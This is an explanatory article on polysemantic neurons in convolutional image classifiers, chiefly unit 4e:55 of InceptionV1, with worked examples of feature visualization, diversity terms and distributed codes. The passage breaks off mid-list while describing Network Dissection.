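# Polysemantic neurons in convolutional image classifiers: the recorded cases, how they were checked, and how common they are

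## Units, channels and the images that excite them

A polysemantic neuron is a unit in a neural network that responds strongly to two or more unrelated kinds of input. For example, unit 55 of layer mixed4e in the network InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers study single units because a network's weights connect one unit to another, so someone who knows what each unit detects may be able to work out from the weights how the network works. Polysemantic neurons make this harder. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Zoom In* that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the link is effectively 25 connections that can't be considered individually.

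### From pixels to a channel's output

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and outputs a score for each of a fixed list of classes, such as "tabby cat" or "sports car". It receives a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. The classifiers discussed here transform these numbers in a long sequence of layers, most of them convolutions.

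A convolution applies small grids of weights called filters. In a simple example, the filter is three pixels wide and three high, with the weights −1, 0 and 1 in each row. The image is greyscale, and every row has the pixel values 1, 1, 1, 4, 4, 1, which form a bright vertical bar on a dark background. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it, sums the nine products and adds a constant called the bias, here −2. It then shifts the filter by one pixel and repeats the calculation.

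| Columns under the filter | Pixel values in each row | Sum of the nine products | With the bias | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 to 4 | 1, 1, 4 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 to 5 | 1, 4, 4 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 to 6 | 4, 4, 1 | −9 | −11 | 0 |

The last step, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Its outputs are called activations, and the grid of activations over all positions of the filter is the activation map. This filter responds where brightness rises from left to right. At the other edge of the bar, where brightness falls, its activation is zero, as it is on the flat background.

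A filter and the map it produces make up one channel. Here, "unit", "neuron" and "channel" all mean one output channel of a convolutional layer, although some authors reserve "neuron" for a channel at a single position. Because the weights are the same at every position, a channel that detects eyes detects them anywhere in the image. A unit in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1 has a 14 by 14 map, so it produces 196 activations for each image. Researchers usually rank images by the largest of these activations.

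Training determines what a filter detects by gradually adjusting its weights until the network's final scores agree with the labels on a large collection of example images. After the first layer, filters take the channels of the layer below as input instead of pixels. A filter in the third convolutional layer of AlexNet covers three by three positions in 256 channels, so it has 2,304 weights. The filter adds its weighted inputs into one sum, so the result doesn't indicate which inputs contributed to it. An activation of 7 could come from whiskers or from a radiator grille, and the next layer would receive the same 7.

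The receptive field of a unit is the part of the image that can affect one of its activations. It widens with depth, since each activation depends on a neighbourhood of activations in the layer below. Calculated from the filter sizes that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) published in *Going deeper with convolutions*, the receptive fields in InceptionV1 are 7 pixels wide in the first layer, 19 in the third, and at most 59 in mixed3a and 91 in mixed3b. From mixed4b on, the widest field exceeds the 224 pixels of the image. A researcher can therefore cut out the small patch that made an early unit fire strongly and ignore the rest of the image, but for a unit in mixed4e the patch is in principle more or less the whole photograph.

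### The networks and their training images

AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet recognition contest, has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the layer below.

InceptionV1 won the same contest in 2014 under the name GoogLeNet, which is still used. It has 22 layers with weights but, by Szegedy and colleagues' count, a twelfth as many parameters as AlexNet. Its building block, the Inception module, runs 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 convolutions alongside a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood, then joins the resulting channels into one layer. The network starts with three ordinary convolutions, conv2d0 to conv2d2, followed by nine modules, mixed3a to mixed5b. Interpretability researchers commonly treat the nine modules as the network's main layers, and *Summit* (2019), a system for visualizing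 what a classifier has learned, uses the same convention. The label 4e:55 means unit 55 of layer mixed4e.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced residual networks, or ResNets. A plain 34-layer network had fitted its training images worse than an 18-layer one, and the paper added shortcut connections to fix this. A block of two or three convolutions computes some function F(x) of its input x, and the block's output is F(x) + x. The addition is done channel by channel, so within a group of equally wide blocks, the activation of unit 7 in one block is added directly to unit 7 in the next. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 each have four such groups, which widely used software names layer1 to layer4.

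| Network | Units per layer |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 in its five convolutional layers |
| InceptionV1, first convolutions | conv2d0 64, conv2d1 64, conv2d2 192 |
| InceptionV1, modules | mixed3a 256, mixed3b 480, mixed4a to mixed4c 512 each, mixed4d 528, mixed4e 832, mixed5a 832, mixed5b 1,024 |
| ResNet-18 | layer1 64, layer2 128, layer3 256, layer4 512 |
| ResNet-50 | layer1 256, layer2 512, layer3 1,024, layer4 2,048 |

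The nine modules of InceptionV1 together have 5,488 units, more than one person is likely to examine carefully. The ResNet figures count the channels that leave each group of blocks. Every block in ResNet-50 also contains narrower convolutions, which are 512 channels wide in layer4, so a proportion calculated with those included would have a different denominator.

Most of the work on these networks used training images from ImageNet, a collection of some 14 million pictures. The relevant part is the contest subset, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. It has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, with one label per image. Of the classes, 120 are dog breeds, so networks trained on this set have many units that respond to the heads, snouts and fur of dogs.

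Places365, the other training set, has labels for scenes instead of objects. Its standard version, described in *Places* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2016), contains 1,803,460 training images in 365 categories such as bedroom or canyon. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet and GoogLeNet on it, so the same architecture exists in several trained versions. A unit's number identifies it only within one version. Unit 55 of mixed4e in a copy trained on scenes has the same position as the cat-and-car unit but is otherwise unrelated to it.

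### Collecting the images that excite a unit

The older of the two ways to find out what a unit responds to comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in a cat's visual cortex while showing the cat pictures, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at a certain angle. To do the equivalent for a classifier, researchers run a whole dataset through the network, record the unit's highest activation on each image, and rank the images by that value. The images at the top of the ranking are called the unit's top-activating images.

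The images that most excite a unit are useful because they are real, varied photographs. Those for a dog detector will show dogs from the front and from the side, and nobody has to guess beforehand that the unit responds to both. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) recommended looking across the whole range of activations to see what excites a unit mildly as well as strongly.

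Many people look at the nine images that excite a unit most. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) reported this habit in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* and warned that the nine may all show one of several kinds of thing the unit responds to. This is a serious limitation for a report of polysemanticity, because nine images out of 50,000 are the top 0.018 per cent, and a second meaning that excites the unit only slightly less than the first could be missing from them.

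Another problem is that photographs contain more than one thing. If a picture of a bird on a branch excites a unit, Nguyen and colleagues observed, it remains unclear whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. More pictures help only if birds sometimes appear without branches. Russakovsky and colleagues provided a rough measure of the problem in ImageNet when they found that the labelled object fills 35.8 per cent of the picture for the average class. The rest is grass, water, hands, furniture and whatever else tends to appear with the object, so the images that most excite a unit that responds to grass will include many cows. Searching a dataset also can't reveal a stimulus that would excite the unit but appears in none of the photographs.

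### Making an image that excites a unit

The second way starts from the network. Because every step from pixels to activation is a calculation with known weights, one can compute how much the activation would rise or fall if any one pixel value changed slightly. The list of these 150,528 sensitivities is the gradient. Feature visualization, also known as activation maximization, uses it as follows. Begin with an image x of random noise, compute the activation a(x) and its gradient, move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and repeat:

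xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ

Here ε is the size of the step. This is gradient ascent, which uses the same kind of arithmetic as training a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Researchers can maximize the activation at one position or across the channel's whole map. Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* were made the second way. In the early layers, each activation depends on a small patch of the image, so the pictures in *Feature Visualization — Appendix* show the same small texture repeated over the whole square.

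Without further constraints, the method described above tends to produce high-frequency noise that strongly excites the unit but resembles nothing recognizable. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not fully understand why, though they traced part of the problem to layers that skip positions. Researchers address it by constraining the image, which they call regularization. They can subtract a penalty R(x) for abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, so that the procedure maximizes a(x) − R(x) instead of a(x), or they can disturb the image before each step. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran 2,560 steps per picture, and before each one they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to five per cent and rotated it by up to five degrees. This suppresses patterns that excite the unit only in one exact alignment.

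Researchers must judge how much to constrain the optimized image, and their choice affects what it can prove about the unit. With no constraint, the result is noise. With a very strong constraint, such as a second network trained to generate realistic pictures, the result looks like a photograph, but it is no longer certain whether a given detail came from the unit or from the generator.

The method helps identify what causes a unit to respond. Apart from what the constraints contribute, everything in the finished image is there because it raised the activation. If a unit responds to birds and is indifferent to branches, adding a branch would not raise the activation, so the image should not contain one. The method is less good at showing the range of images that excite a unit. It ordinarily returns one extreme image, and Nguyen and colleagues noted that starting again from different noise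 often produces a similar one. It also does not isolate what is peculiar to a unit. In their example, an image that maximizes the score for hartebeest, an African antelope, is likely to excite the unit for impala too, because the two animals look alike. The images can also be hard to interpret. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), a study of the same network, calls those for the mixed4 layers very abstract and uses photographs to interpret them. The two agree more often than not.

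Unit 4a:143 shows how each method can help correct a misreading of the other. The plain optimized image has two eyes under downward-curving edges, which alone might suggest that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then optimized several images together, adding a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of these images had no eyes, and one had edges curving upward, but all had fur. The photographs broadly supported this, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled a dog's coat. Someone who had seen only the photographs might well have concluded that the unit had two separate meanings, dogs and spoons.

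Opinions differ on how far to trust optimized pictures, but Olah and colleagues regard them as strong evidence when combined with photographs, because the picture shows what causes the unit to respond and the photographs test whether a second kind of stimulus also excites it. One clear second stimulus is enough to show that a unit has two meanings, but no number of matching photographs can prove that it has only one. For the curve detectors of mixed3b, Olah and colleagues gave seven separate arguments, including tests with artificial curves drawn at every angle and a copy of the detectors with weights set by hand, and still granted that some rare second stimulus might exist.

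## The unit for cat faces and car fronts in InceptionV1

The best-known polysemantic unit, 4e:55, first appeared in a short passage of *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, November 2017). The paper first shows unit 5a:9, which responds to many kinds of ball, as an example where varied images express a mostly coherent idea. It then presents 4e:55 as a strange mixture of ideas, because the unit responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies. The evidence is an ordinary optimized image, a set of images optimized together to differ from one another, and photographs that activate the unit. According to the caption, the set of optimized images shows cats, foxes and cars.

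### Optimizing several images together

Plain optimization can miss a second meaning because gradient ascent changes the current image in whatever way raises the activation most. Once a patch of noise begins to resemble a cat's face, adding a whisker will probably raise the activation of 4e:55 more than adding a piece of bumper, so the image becomes more and more like a cat. The developers of Lucent, a feature visualization library, give this as the reason for including a diversity option.

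When a unit responds to several kinds of picture, plain optimization can also blend them. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) observed in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* that it tends to produce inappropriate mixes of colours, object parts and scales, so a viewer may mistake two ordinary objects for one odd one.

The method in *Feature Visualization* starts several images from noise and changes them all at once:

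1. Run each image through the network as far as the chosen layer.
2. For each image, compute how strongly every pair of channels in that layer fires at the same positions. The resulting table is called a Gram matrix.
3. Measure how similar the Gram matrices of each pair of images are, add up the similarities and put a minus sign in front. This is the diversity term.
4. Add the diversity term, multiplied by some weight λ, to the activations of the chosen unit. Move all the images a small step in the direction that raises the total, and repeat.

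If hᵢ(s) is the activation of channel i at position s, the entry of the Gram matrix for channels i and j is

Gᵢⱼ = Σₛ hᵢ(s) · hⱼ(s)

The diversity term for a set of images p, q, … is

C = − Σₚ Σ_{q≠p} (vec(Gₚ) · vec(G_q)) / (‖vec(Gₚ)‖ ‖vec(G_q)‖)

where vec(G) is the matrix written out as one long list of numbers. The fraction is the cosine similarity of two such lists. It equals 1 when they are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common. Layer mixed4e has 832 channels, so each list has 692,224 entries.

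Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert borrowed the Gram matrix from style transfer, a technique for repainting a photograph in the style of a painting. The matrix is useful here because it doesn't depend on where things are in the image. In the following made-up example, a layer has four positions and two channels, one for fur and one for shiny metal.

| Image | Fur channel | Metal channel | Fur × fur | Fur × metal | Metal × metal |
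|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face on the left | 2, 2, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat face on the right | 0, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Car front | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2, 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Moving the cat's face sideways changes the image at almost every position but leaves the Gram matrix the same, so the similarity between the two cat images is still 1. The similarity between a cat image and the car image is 18/82, or about 0.22.

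Suppose that a cat face raises the unit's activation to 10 and a car front raises it to 8. Without the diversity term, two cats score 20 and a cat and a car score 18, so the procedure favors two cats. With the term, which counts each pair twice, the scores become 20 − 2λ and 18 − 0.44λ. The cat and car then score higher when λ exceeds about 1.3.

By the same arithmetic, if the unit ignored cars, the second score would be 10 − 0.44λ, and the optimization would still favor the car once λ exceeded about 6.4. A heavy enough diversity term will therefore put things into the images that do nothing for the unit. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert reported that the pressure to be different can make unrelated details appear, and gave eyes as an example. This is a problem for 4e:55, because eyes are part of what the unit is supposed to respond to. The deciding evidence has to come from the photographs,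 because the diversity term has no influence on which photographs excite a unit.

The method also doesn't sort a unit's stimuli neatly. The images for the ball unit, for example, didn't clearly separate soccer balls from tennis balls. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert acknowledged that grouping photographs can split the kinds more naturally, though it may be less helpful for predicting what the network will do with different data. They also said they understood little about the relative benefits of different diversity terms.

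### How the description changed

In March 2020, Olah and colleagues described 4e:55 as responding to cat faces, particularly the eyes and whiskers, as well as furry cat legs and the shiny fronts of cars. They denied that some subtle feature common to cats and cars explains the response.

Later papers have used the unit as an example. *Semantics and explanation* (2020), on why explanations of a network's decisions can resemble attacks on it, contrasts the unit with the ball unit, which comes close to a human category, whereas cats and cars have no apparent visual, contextual or categorical similarity. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023) cites the unit to introduce polysemanticity before turning to units in a later network, InceptionV3.

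| Source | What 4e:55 responds to |
|---|---|
| *Feature Visualization*, 2017 | Two types of animal face, and car bodies (in the caption: cats, foxes, cars) |
| Olah and colleagues, 2020 | Cat faces, fronts of cars, cat legs |
| *Semantics and explanation*, 2020 | Cats and foxes, but also cars |
| O'Mahony and colleagues, 2023 | Car shields and cat paws |

The 2020 description of the unit omits the foxes listed in 2017, adds legs, and replaces car bodies with car fronts. Olah and colleagues didn't explain the change, and the 2017 article, which they cited for a fuller discussion, doesn't mention legs. They may have looked at more photographs or interpreted the same pictures differently. A pointed face with whiskers could be either a fox or a cat, and ImageNet has many images of both.

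People tend to name whole objects when a unit may respond only to a part. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* gives an example from an earlier layer, unit 372 of mixed3b. Its closest match by correlation is a cat detector, but the unit itself appears to detect whiskers that point left. Calling it a cat detector isn't wrong, but would lead a reader to expect it to respond to a cat seen from behind.

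The number of meanings is just as unsettled. Unit 4e:55 has two meanings if one counts animals and cars, and three if one counts cat faces and cat legs separately. Every version in the table includes part of a furry animal and part of a car, which is enough to call the unit polysemantic despite the disagreements over foxes and legs.

The 2023 retelling by O'Mahony and colleagues is the one to treat with caution. It omits the cat faces, which both original descriptions put first, and adds that the unit is equally likely to respond to cats and cars, at the same time and with the same intensity. Neither original description gives how often or how strongly the unit responds to each.

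### Earlier sightings in AlexNet

Researchers had found similar units before 2017. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that displays the activations of every channel while a network closely related to AlexNet processes webcam pictures. One screenshot shows a cat on a flowered blanket. The nine images that most strongly activate channel 2 of conv5, the last convolutional layer, all show dog faces, but in the webcam picture the channel responded to the flowers.

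Yosinski and colleagues noted that anyone relying on the top nine images would have missed the flowers. The evidence for this second meaning is one webcam frame and some traces of flowers in the channel's optimized images. That is thin, but the two kinds of evidence don't depend on each other. The observation is in a figure caption, and the paper's main text focuses on the opposite finding, that many channels in conv4 and conv5 detect one recognizable thing such as text, fruit or faces.

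The same caption describes channel 151. Its top nine images are all human faces, but it also responds to the faces of cats and lions. The single idea "face" covers all of these, so they are better described as facets, meaning different-looking kinds of input that excite the same unit.

A year later, Nguyen and colleagues tried to display facets systematically. For each unit, they took the 1,000 validation images that activated it most, grouped them by similarity, averaged 15 images from each group, and started the optimization from each average instead of from noise. If a unit responds to several kinds of picture, the different starting points should lead to different results. This worked well for the output units. For the "movie theater" unit, for instance, it produced images of both the rows of seats inside and the lit façade outside.

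The results were more confusing in AlexNet's fully connected layers. Optimizing an image to activate one unit in fc6, the first of these layers, produced what looked like a cross between a scuba diver and a turtle. The unit's top 15 images also included whales and sharks, which suggested "something underwater", but bells, human faces and trucks appeared further down the top 1,000. Starting the optimization from an average of faces or of cars still produced a turtle wearing goggles.

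Nguyen and colleagues then traced the unit's activation back to the pixels responsible for it. In the turtle, the bell, the human head and the car wheel, the most important region was a round pattern resembling goggles. The unit may combine unrelated concepts, or it may respond to round, goggle-like shapes wherever they occur, in which case it has one meaning that is hard to name. Nguyen and colleagues leaned towards a combination with one main facet, but in the preprint of *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) they wrote that it was unclear exactly what feature the unit detects.

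*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) credits the 2016 paper's supplement and the 2017 article as perhaps the first to identify such units explicitly in image classifiers. That seems fair if "explicitly" is read strictly. Yosinski and colleagues had mentioned the dog-and-flower channel earlier, but only in passing, and Nguyen and colleagues doubted their own example. The passage on 4e:55 contains the first unhedged claim that one unit has unrelated meanings.

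### Who first called them polysemantic

The word "polysemantic" doesn't occur in that passage. It seems to have entered the field a few months later, on 6 March 2018, when *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) described "poly-semantic" neurons that respond to a mixture of salient ideas. The hyphen and quotation marks are in the original, which suggests the word was new. The paper's example was a neuron for "cat" and "car", almost certainly 4e:55. Linguists already used "polysemy" for words with several meanings, and neuroscientists call the equivalent in brains mixed selectivity.

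*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* proposes displays that replace unit numbers with small optimized pictures, so that a user sees a floppy ear instead of an index. Such a display misleads if a unit responds to several things and its picture shows only one of them. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues suggested showing several diverse pictures for each unit, or replacing single units with combinations that have clearer meanings. They chose GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), the network that contains the most famous polysemantic unit, because its units seemed unusually meaningful compared with those of other networks.

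By 2020 "polysemantic" was written without a hyphen, and Olah and colleagues included it in a glossary with the cat and car unit as the example. They gave "pure" as the opposite term, for a feature that responds to only one underlying property of the scene.

### What the unit implies for reading a network

In 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concluded from unit 4e:55 that single units are not necessarily the right way to divide up a network's knowledge. The alternative is a direction, a weighted combination of the units in a layer. If a network stores "cat face" as a particular mixture of forty units, it will be hard to find by inspecting those units one at a time.

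A direction isn't automatically easier to interpret than a single unit. Earlier studies had disagreed on whether single units are any easier to interpret than random directions. In 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that, in their experience, random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than single units did. Single units are therefore a better starting point than random directions, though still sometimes the wrong choice. The three also wrote that they had almost no clue how to find the good directions.

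The second conclusion, from 2020, concerns the weights. Suppose that 4e:55 has an activation of 7 and its weight to some unit in mixed5a is 0.5. Ignoring the intermediate steps, the later unit receives 3.5 whether a cat or a car produced the activation. If the later unit responds to both dog heads and wheels, the weight makes both cats and cars count as evidence for both dog heads and wheels. Only cars as evidence for wheels makes much sense, but training can't strengthen that pairing without strengthening the other three, because all four share one weight.

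If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the connection between them covers 25 pairs of meanings, the figure Olah and colleagues gave. A path through a third layer whose units also have five meanings covers 125 combinations.

Polysemanticity may be a greater obstacle for the researcher than for the network. Black and colleagues give an example of two units, one that responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another that responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. Both feed a car detector in the next layer. Suppose each contributes 1 when it fires and the car detector has a bias of −1.5. A cat ear alone gives 1 − 1.5, which the ReLU sets to zero, whereas a car wheel excites both units and gives 0.5. The detector gets the right answer although neither of its inputs has a clear meaning. A researcher would learn little from examining the two weights separately, but could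 work out what the units have in common by considering them together.

Olah and colleagues thought polysemantic units could still be studied, since one can list the cases in which such a unit fires and reason about its connections to some extent. They hoped for a more complete solution, either by "unfolding" a trained network into an equivalent one with pure features or by training networks that don't develop polysemantic units.

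### Other cases in InceptionV1

Apart from 4e:55, most of the published cases from InceptionV1 are described only briefly. The appendix to *Feature Visualization*, by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, reports that units with several unrelated concepts begin to appear in mixed4d. It describes one mixed4e unit that responds to turtle shells and to fretted instruments such as guitars, and another that responds to satellite dishes and sombreros. It adds that the concepts of a mixed4e unit usually still look alike. Sombreros and satellite dishes are both wide, shallow discs, so that unit might simply detect a shape. The cat and car unit is harder to explain this way, which is presumably one reason it became the standard example.

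Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, found more of these look-alike cases and tested them experimentally. They averaged a whole layer's activations over many similar image patches and visualized each average, so their detectors are combinations of units rather than single units. A detector that supports the class "steam locomotive" also helps the network recognize scuba divers' air tanks. Another seems to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to the white teeth and pink mouth of a shark.

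To check, Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's answer changed to "great white shark". When they enlarged the baseball, the answer became "baseball". They tried ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each, and the patches switched the answer to the intended class about two times in five. This is stronger evidence than a picture of what excites a detector, because it shows that the double role affects the network's final answer. Nobody has published a comparable test for 4e:55, such as pasting a car front into a photograph and checking whether the network becomes more confident that the photograph shows a cat.

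In 2022, Black and colleagues reported another unit, number 233 of the layer they call inception5a, which corresponds to mixed5a. They wrote that it seems to respond to dog noses and metal poles, and maybe to boats, based on a display of the images that excite it. A dog's nose and a metal pole can both be dark and shiny, so this case is less clear than the unit for cat faces and car fronts. Black and colleagues used the version of the network distributed with the software library PyTorch, which includes batch normalization, a step that rescales each channel's values. The original network has no such step, so the number 233 doesn't identify the same unit there.

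## Polysemantic, multifaceted and distributed: three different things

The uncertainty over whether 4e:55 has two meanings or three is partly about terminology. A unit that responds to things that look different may be polysemantic, or it may detect one thing that varies in appearance.

### The definitions

In the glossary that Olah and colleagues published in 2020, a "feature" is any function that turns the input into a single number, so a unit is a feature, and so is a weighted combination of units. A "latent variable" is the one underlying property that a pure feature responds to, such as the presence of a dog's head. A multifaceted feature responds to several different cases. A polysemantic feature is a special case of a multifaceted feature that responds to several unrelated latent variables.

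Every polysemantic unit is therefore multifaceted, but a multifaceted unit can still be pure. For example, a unit that fires for dog heads seen from the left and from the right responds to two cases of one latent variable. This is called invariance, because the response stays the same while the appearance of the dog head changes.

The hard part is defining "unrelated", which the glossary doesn't do. One way to make the idea more exact is to take the set S of all the kinds of stimulus that strongly excite a unit, and a list C of concepts. The unit is multifaceted if S has two or more members. It is pure if one concept in C covers everything in S and little else, and polysemantic if that takes two or more concepts from C. Without "little else", the concept "physical object" would make 4e:55 pure because it covers both cat faces and car fronts, even though it also covers thousands of things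 that don't excite the unit.

Visual similarity is a poor guide to whether stimuli are related. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen and colleagues found that AlexNet's output unit for "grocery store" responds to rows of produce, to a scene with a cashier and to the front of the shop seen from the car park. A heap of oranges and a building look about as different as a cat and a car. The unit counts as pure only because people have the concept of a grocery store and ImageNet has a label for it. By contrast, the mixed4e unit for sombreros and satellite dishes responds to things that look alike but have different names and uses.

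Researchers have tried to replace human judgement with a measurement. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) turns each of a unit's example images into a vector, splits the vectors into two groups with a standard clustering method, and adds up the vectors in each group. The more the two sums diverge, the higher the polysemanticity score. Relatedness is therefore measured by distance, but the distances depend on how the images were turned into vectors, so the list of concepts is now built into that step.

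### Dog heads, balls and fur

The clearest multifaceted unit that isn't polysemantic is the dog-head detector in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues traced how the network builds it over three layers. Two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, inhibit each other at each step. Units at the end respond to heads facing in either direction. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

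A simplified version shows what the inhibition does. Let l be the evidence for a left-facing head and r the evidence for a right-facing one. The left pathway computes ReLU(l − r), the right pathway computes ReLU(r − l), and the final unit adds them to get |l − r|. A left-facing head with l = 5 and r = 0 gives 5, as does its mirror image. A jumble of eyes, fur and snouts with l = r = 5 gives 0, whereas a unit that added l and r would give 10. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced this arrangement, because a detector for the jumble would have been easier to build. They also noted more direct routes from eyes and fur to the head units, so the cancellation in the real network is presumably incomplete.

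The wiring is good evidence that the unit responds to two separate cases, but it can't show by itself that they are one concept, because a unit that joined a cat pathway to a car pathway would also combine two cases. The two dog cases count as one concept because both pathways detect the same parts in mirrored positions, and "dog head" describes both.

Unit 5a:9 is a less certain case. Its published stimuli are all balls of various kinds, but ImageNet has separate classes for soccer balls, tennis balls and golf balls, so a researcher who used the class names as the list of concepts would have to give the unit several meanings. Few people would call it polysemantic, because "ball" is an ordinary concept that existed before anyone looked at the unit. *Feature Visualization* doesn't mention whether the unit also responds to oranges or globes. If it does, "round object" would describe it better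 than "ball", and the unit would still be pure.

Whether unit 4a:143 counts as polysemantic depends on the list of concepts used to label it. If the list contains only objects, the unit has two unrelated meanings, dogs and spoons, but if it includes textures, the unit has one, a fur-like surface. The optimized images favour the texture interpretation. Unlike the object interpretation, it also implies that the unit should respond weakly to the Mexican hairless, a dog breed with its own ImageNet class.

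The fur unit is an example of a general difficulty. Olah and colleagues pointed out that a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies could be highly correlated but still differ in important ways, and that people who argue about such units often lack clear words for the difference.

Multifaceted units are common enough that different-looking top images are only weak evidence that a unit is polysemantic. Nguyen and colleagues displayed facets for example units from every layer of their AlexNet variant and saw no noticeable differences between facets in the first two layers. From conv3 upwards, the facets differed first in rotation, pose and colour, then in the number of objects, and finally in the type of object. The researchers picked the examples by hand, so the results show a trend across layers but not how common multifaceted units are.

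Like the underwater unit, other units in fc6 and fc7 seemed to blend very different things. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that their clustering might have caused this by putting several kinds of image into one group.

### Class selectivity and distributed codes

Low class selectivity is easily mistaken for polysemanticity. Class selectivity is the degree to which a unit's activation depends on the label of the image. A common index takes the unit's mean activation for its best class, m, and its mean activation over all the other classes, o, and computes (m − o)/(m + o). The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. Here are three made-up units in a network with 1,000 classes:

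| Unit | Mean activation | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Curve detector | 3 for every class | 0 |
| Dog-head detector | 6 for each of 120 dog breeds, 0 for the rest | 0.79 |
| Cat-and-car detector | 6 for one class of cat and one class of car, 0 for the rest | 0.998 |

The polysemantic unit has the highest index, and the curve detector, which is pure, has the lowest. Curves appear in pictures of almost everything, so a unit that detects only curves can respond to images of every class.

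Polysemanticity is a property of a unit, whereas a feature has a distributed code if several units carry it together. In the made-up layer below, a 1 means that the stimulus excites the unit.

| Stimulus | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car front | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog head facing left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog head facing right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
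| Tree | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each column shows the meanings of a unit, and each row shows the units that respond to a stimulus. Unit A is polysemantic, and unit B is multifaceted but pure. Trees have a distributed code, but units C and D are both pure. Cats and cars don't have distributed codes, and their rows are identical, so the next layer can't tell them apart. For a network to distinguish them, at least one must also excite another unit. Polysemantic units and distributed codes therefore tend to occur together in practice, which helps to explain why people confuse them.

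Superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units, is one kind of distributed code, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) classifies it. Polysemantic units don't require it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that simply rotating a set of perpendicular feature directions is enough to make units polysemantic. Suppose that a layer has two units and stores two features, cat and car, in this way:

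unit 1 = 0.71 · cat + 0.71 · car

unit 2 = 0.71 · car − 0.71 · cat

Unit 1 is polysemantic because it responds to both cats and cars. But the combination 0.71 · unit 1 − 0.71 · unit 2 equals the cat feature alone, and 0.71 · unit 1 + 0.71 · unit 2 equals the car feature alone. The layer has room for both features and loses no information about them.

### Are single units special?

The example raises the question of why anyone should look at single units. One could describe the activations of a 256-unit layer using one axis per unit or, equally well, using 256 other perpendicular axes, each a weighted mixture of all the units. If single units in trained networks are no more special than such mixtures, a polysemantic unit is no more surprising than a polysemantic mixture.

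Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, argued that the space of activations as a whole, rather than the individual units, holds most of the semantic information. Let φ(x) be the list of a layer's activations for an image x. A unit's top-activating images are those with the largest dot product ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random vector v and looked for the images with the largest ⟨φ(x), v⟩. They used a classifier of handwritten digits and AlexNet, with images that the networks had not trained on. The images for each random direction seemed to share a meaning just as those for each unit did.

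The evidence was a few rows of images, judged by eye, with no count and no raters who didn't know which rows came from units. The digit captions describe one unit as responding to an upper round stroke "or" a lower straight one, and one random direction as responding to an upper straight stroke "or" a lower round one. The paper doesn't discuss whether the two cases in either description share one meaning.

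One reason random directions would produce coherent rows is that images with similar activations get similar scores in any direction. If a picture of a spaniel happens to score highest out of 50,000, other spaniels will probably score nearly as high. Coherent top images are therefore weak evidence that a direction, or a unit, has a single meaning.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used a count instead of judgement by eye. They assembled images labelled for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. They called a unit a detector for a concept if the regions where it fired most strongly overlapped enough with the regions showing the concept. They counted how many different concepts had at least one detector in a layer.

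They applied this to the 256 units of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on scenes:

1. Draw a random rotation Q, a 256 by 256 matrix that turns the axes without changing any distance between activation vectors.
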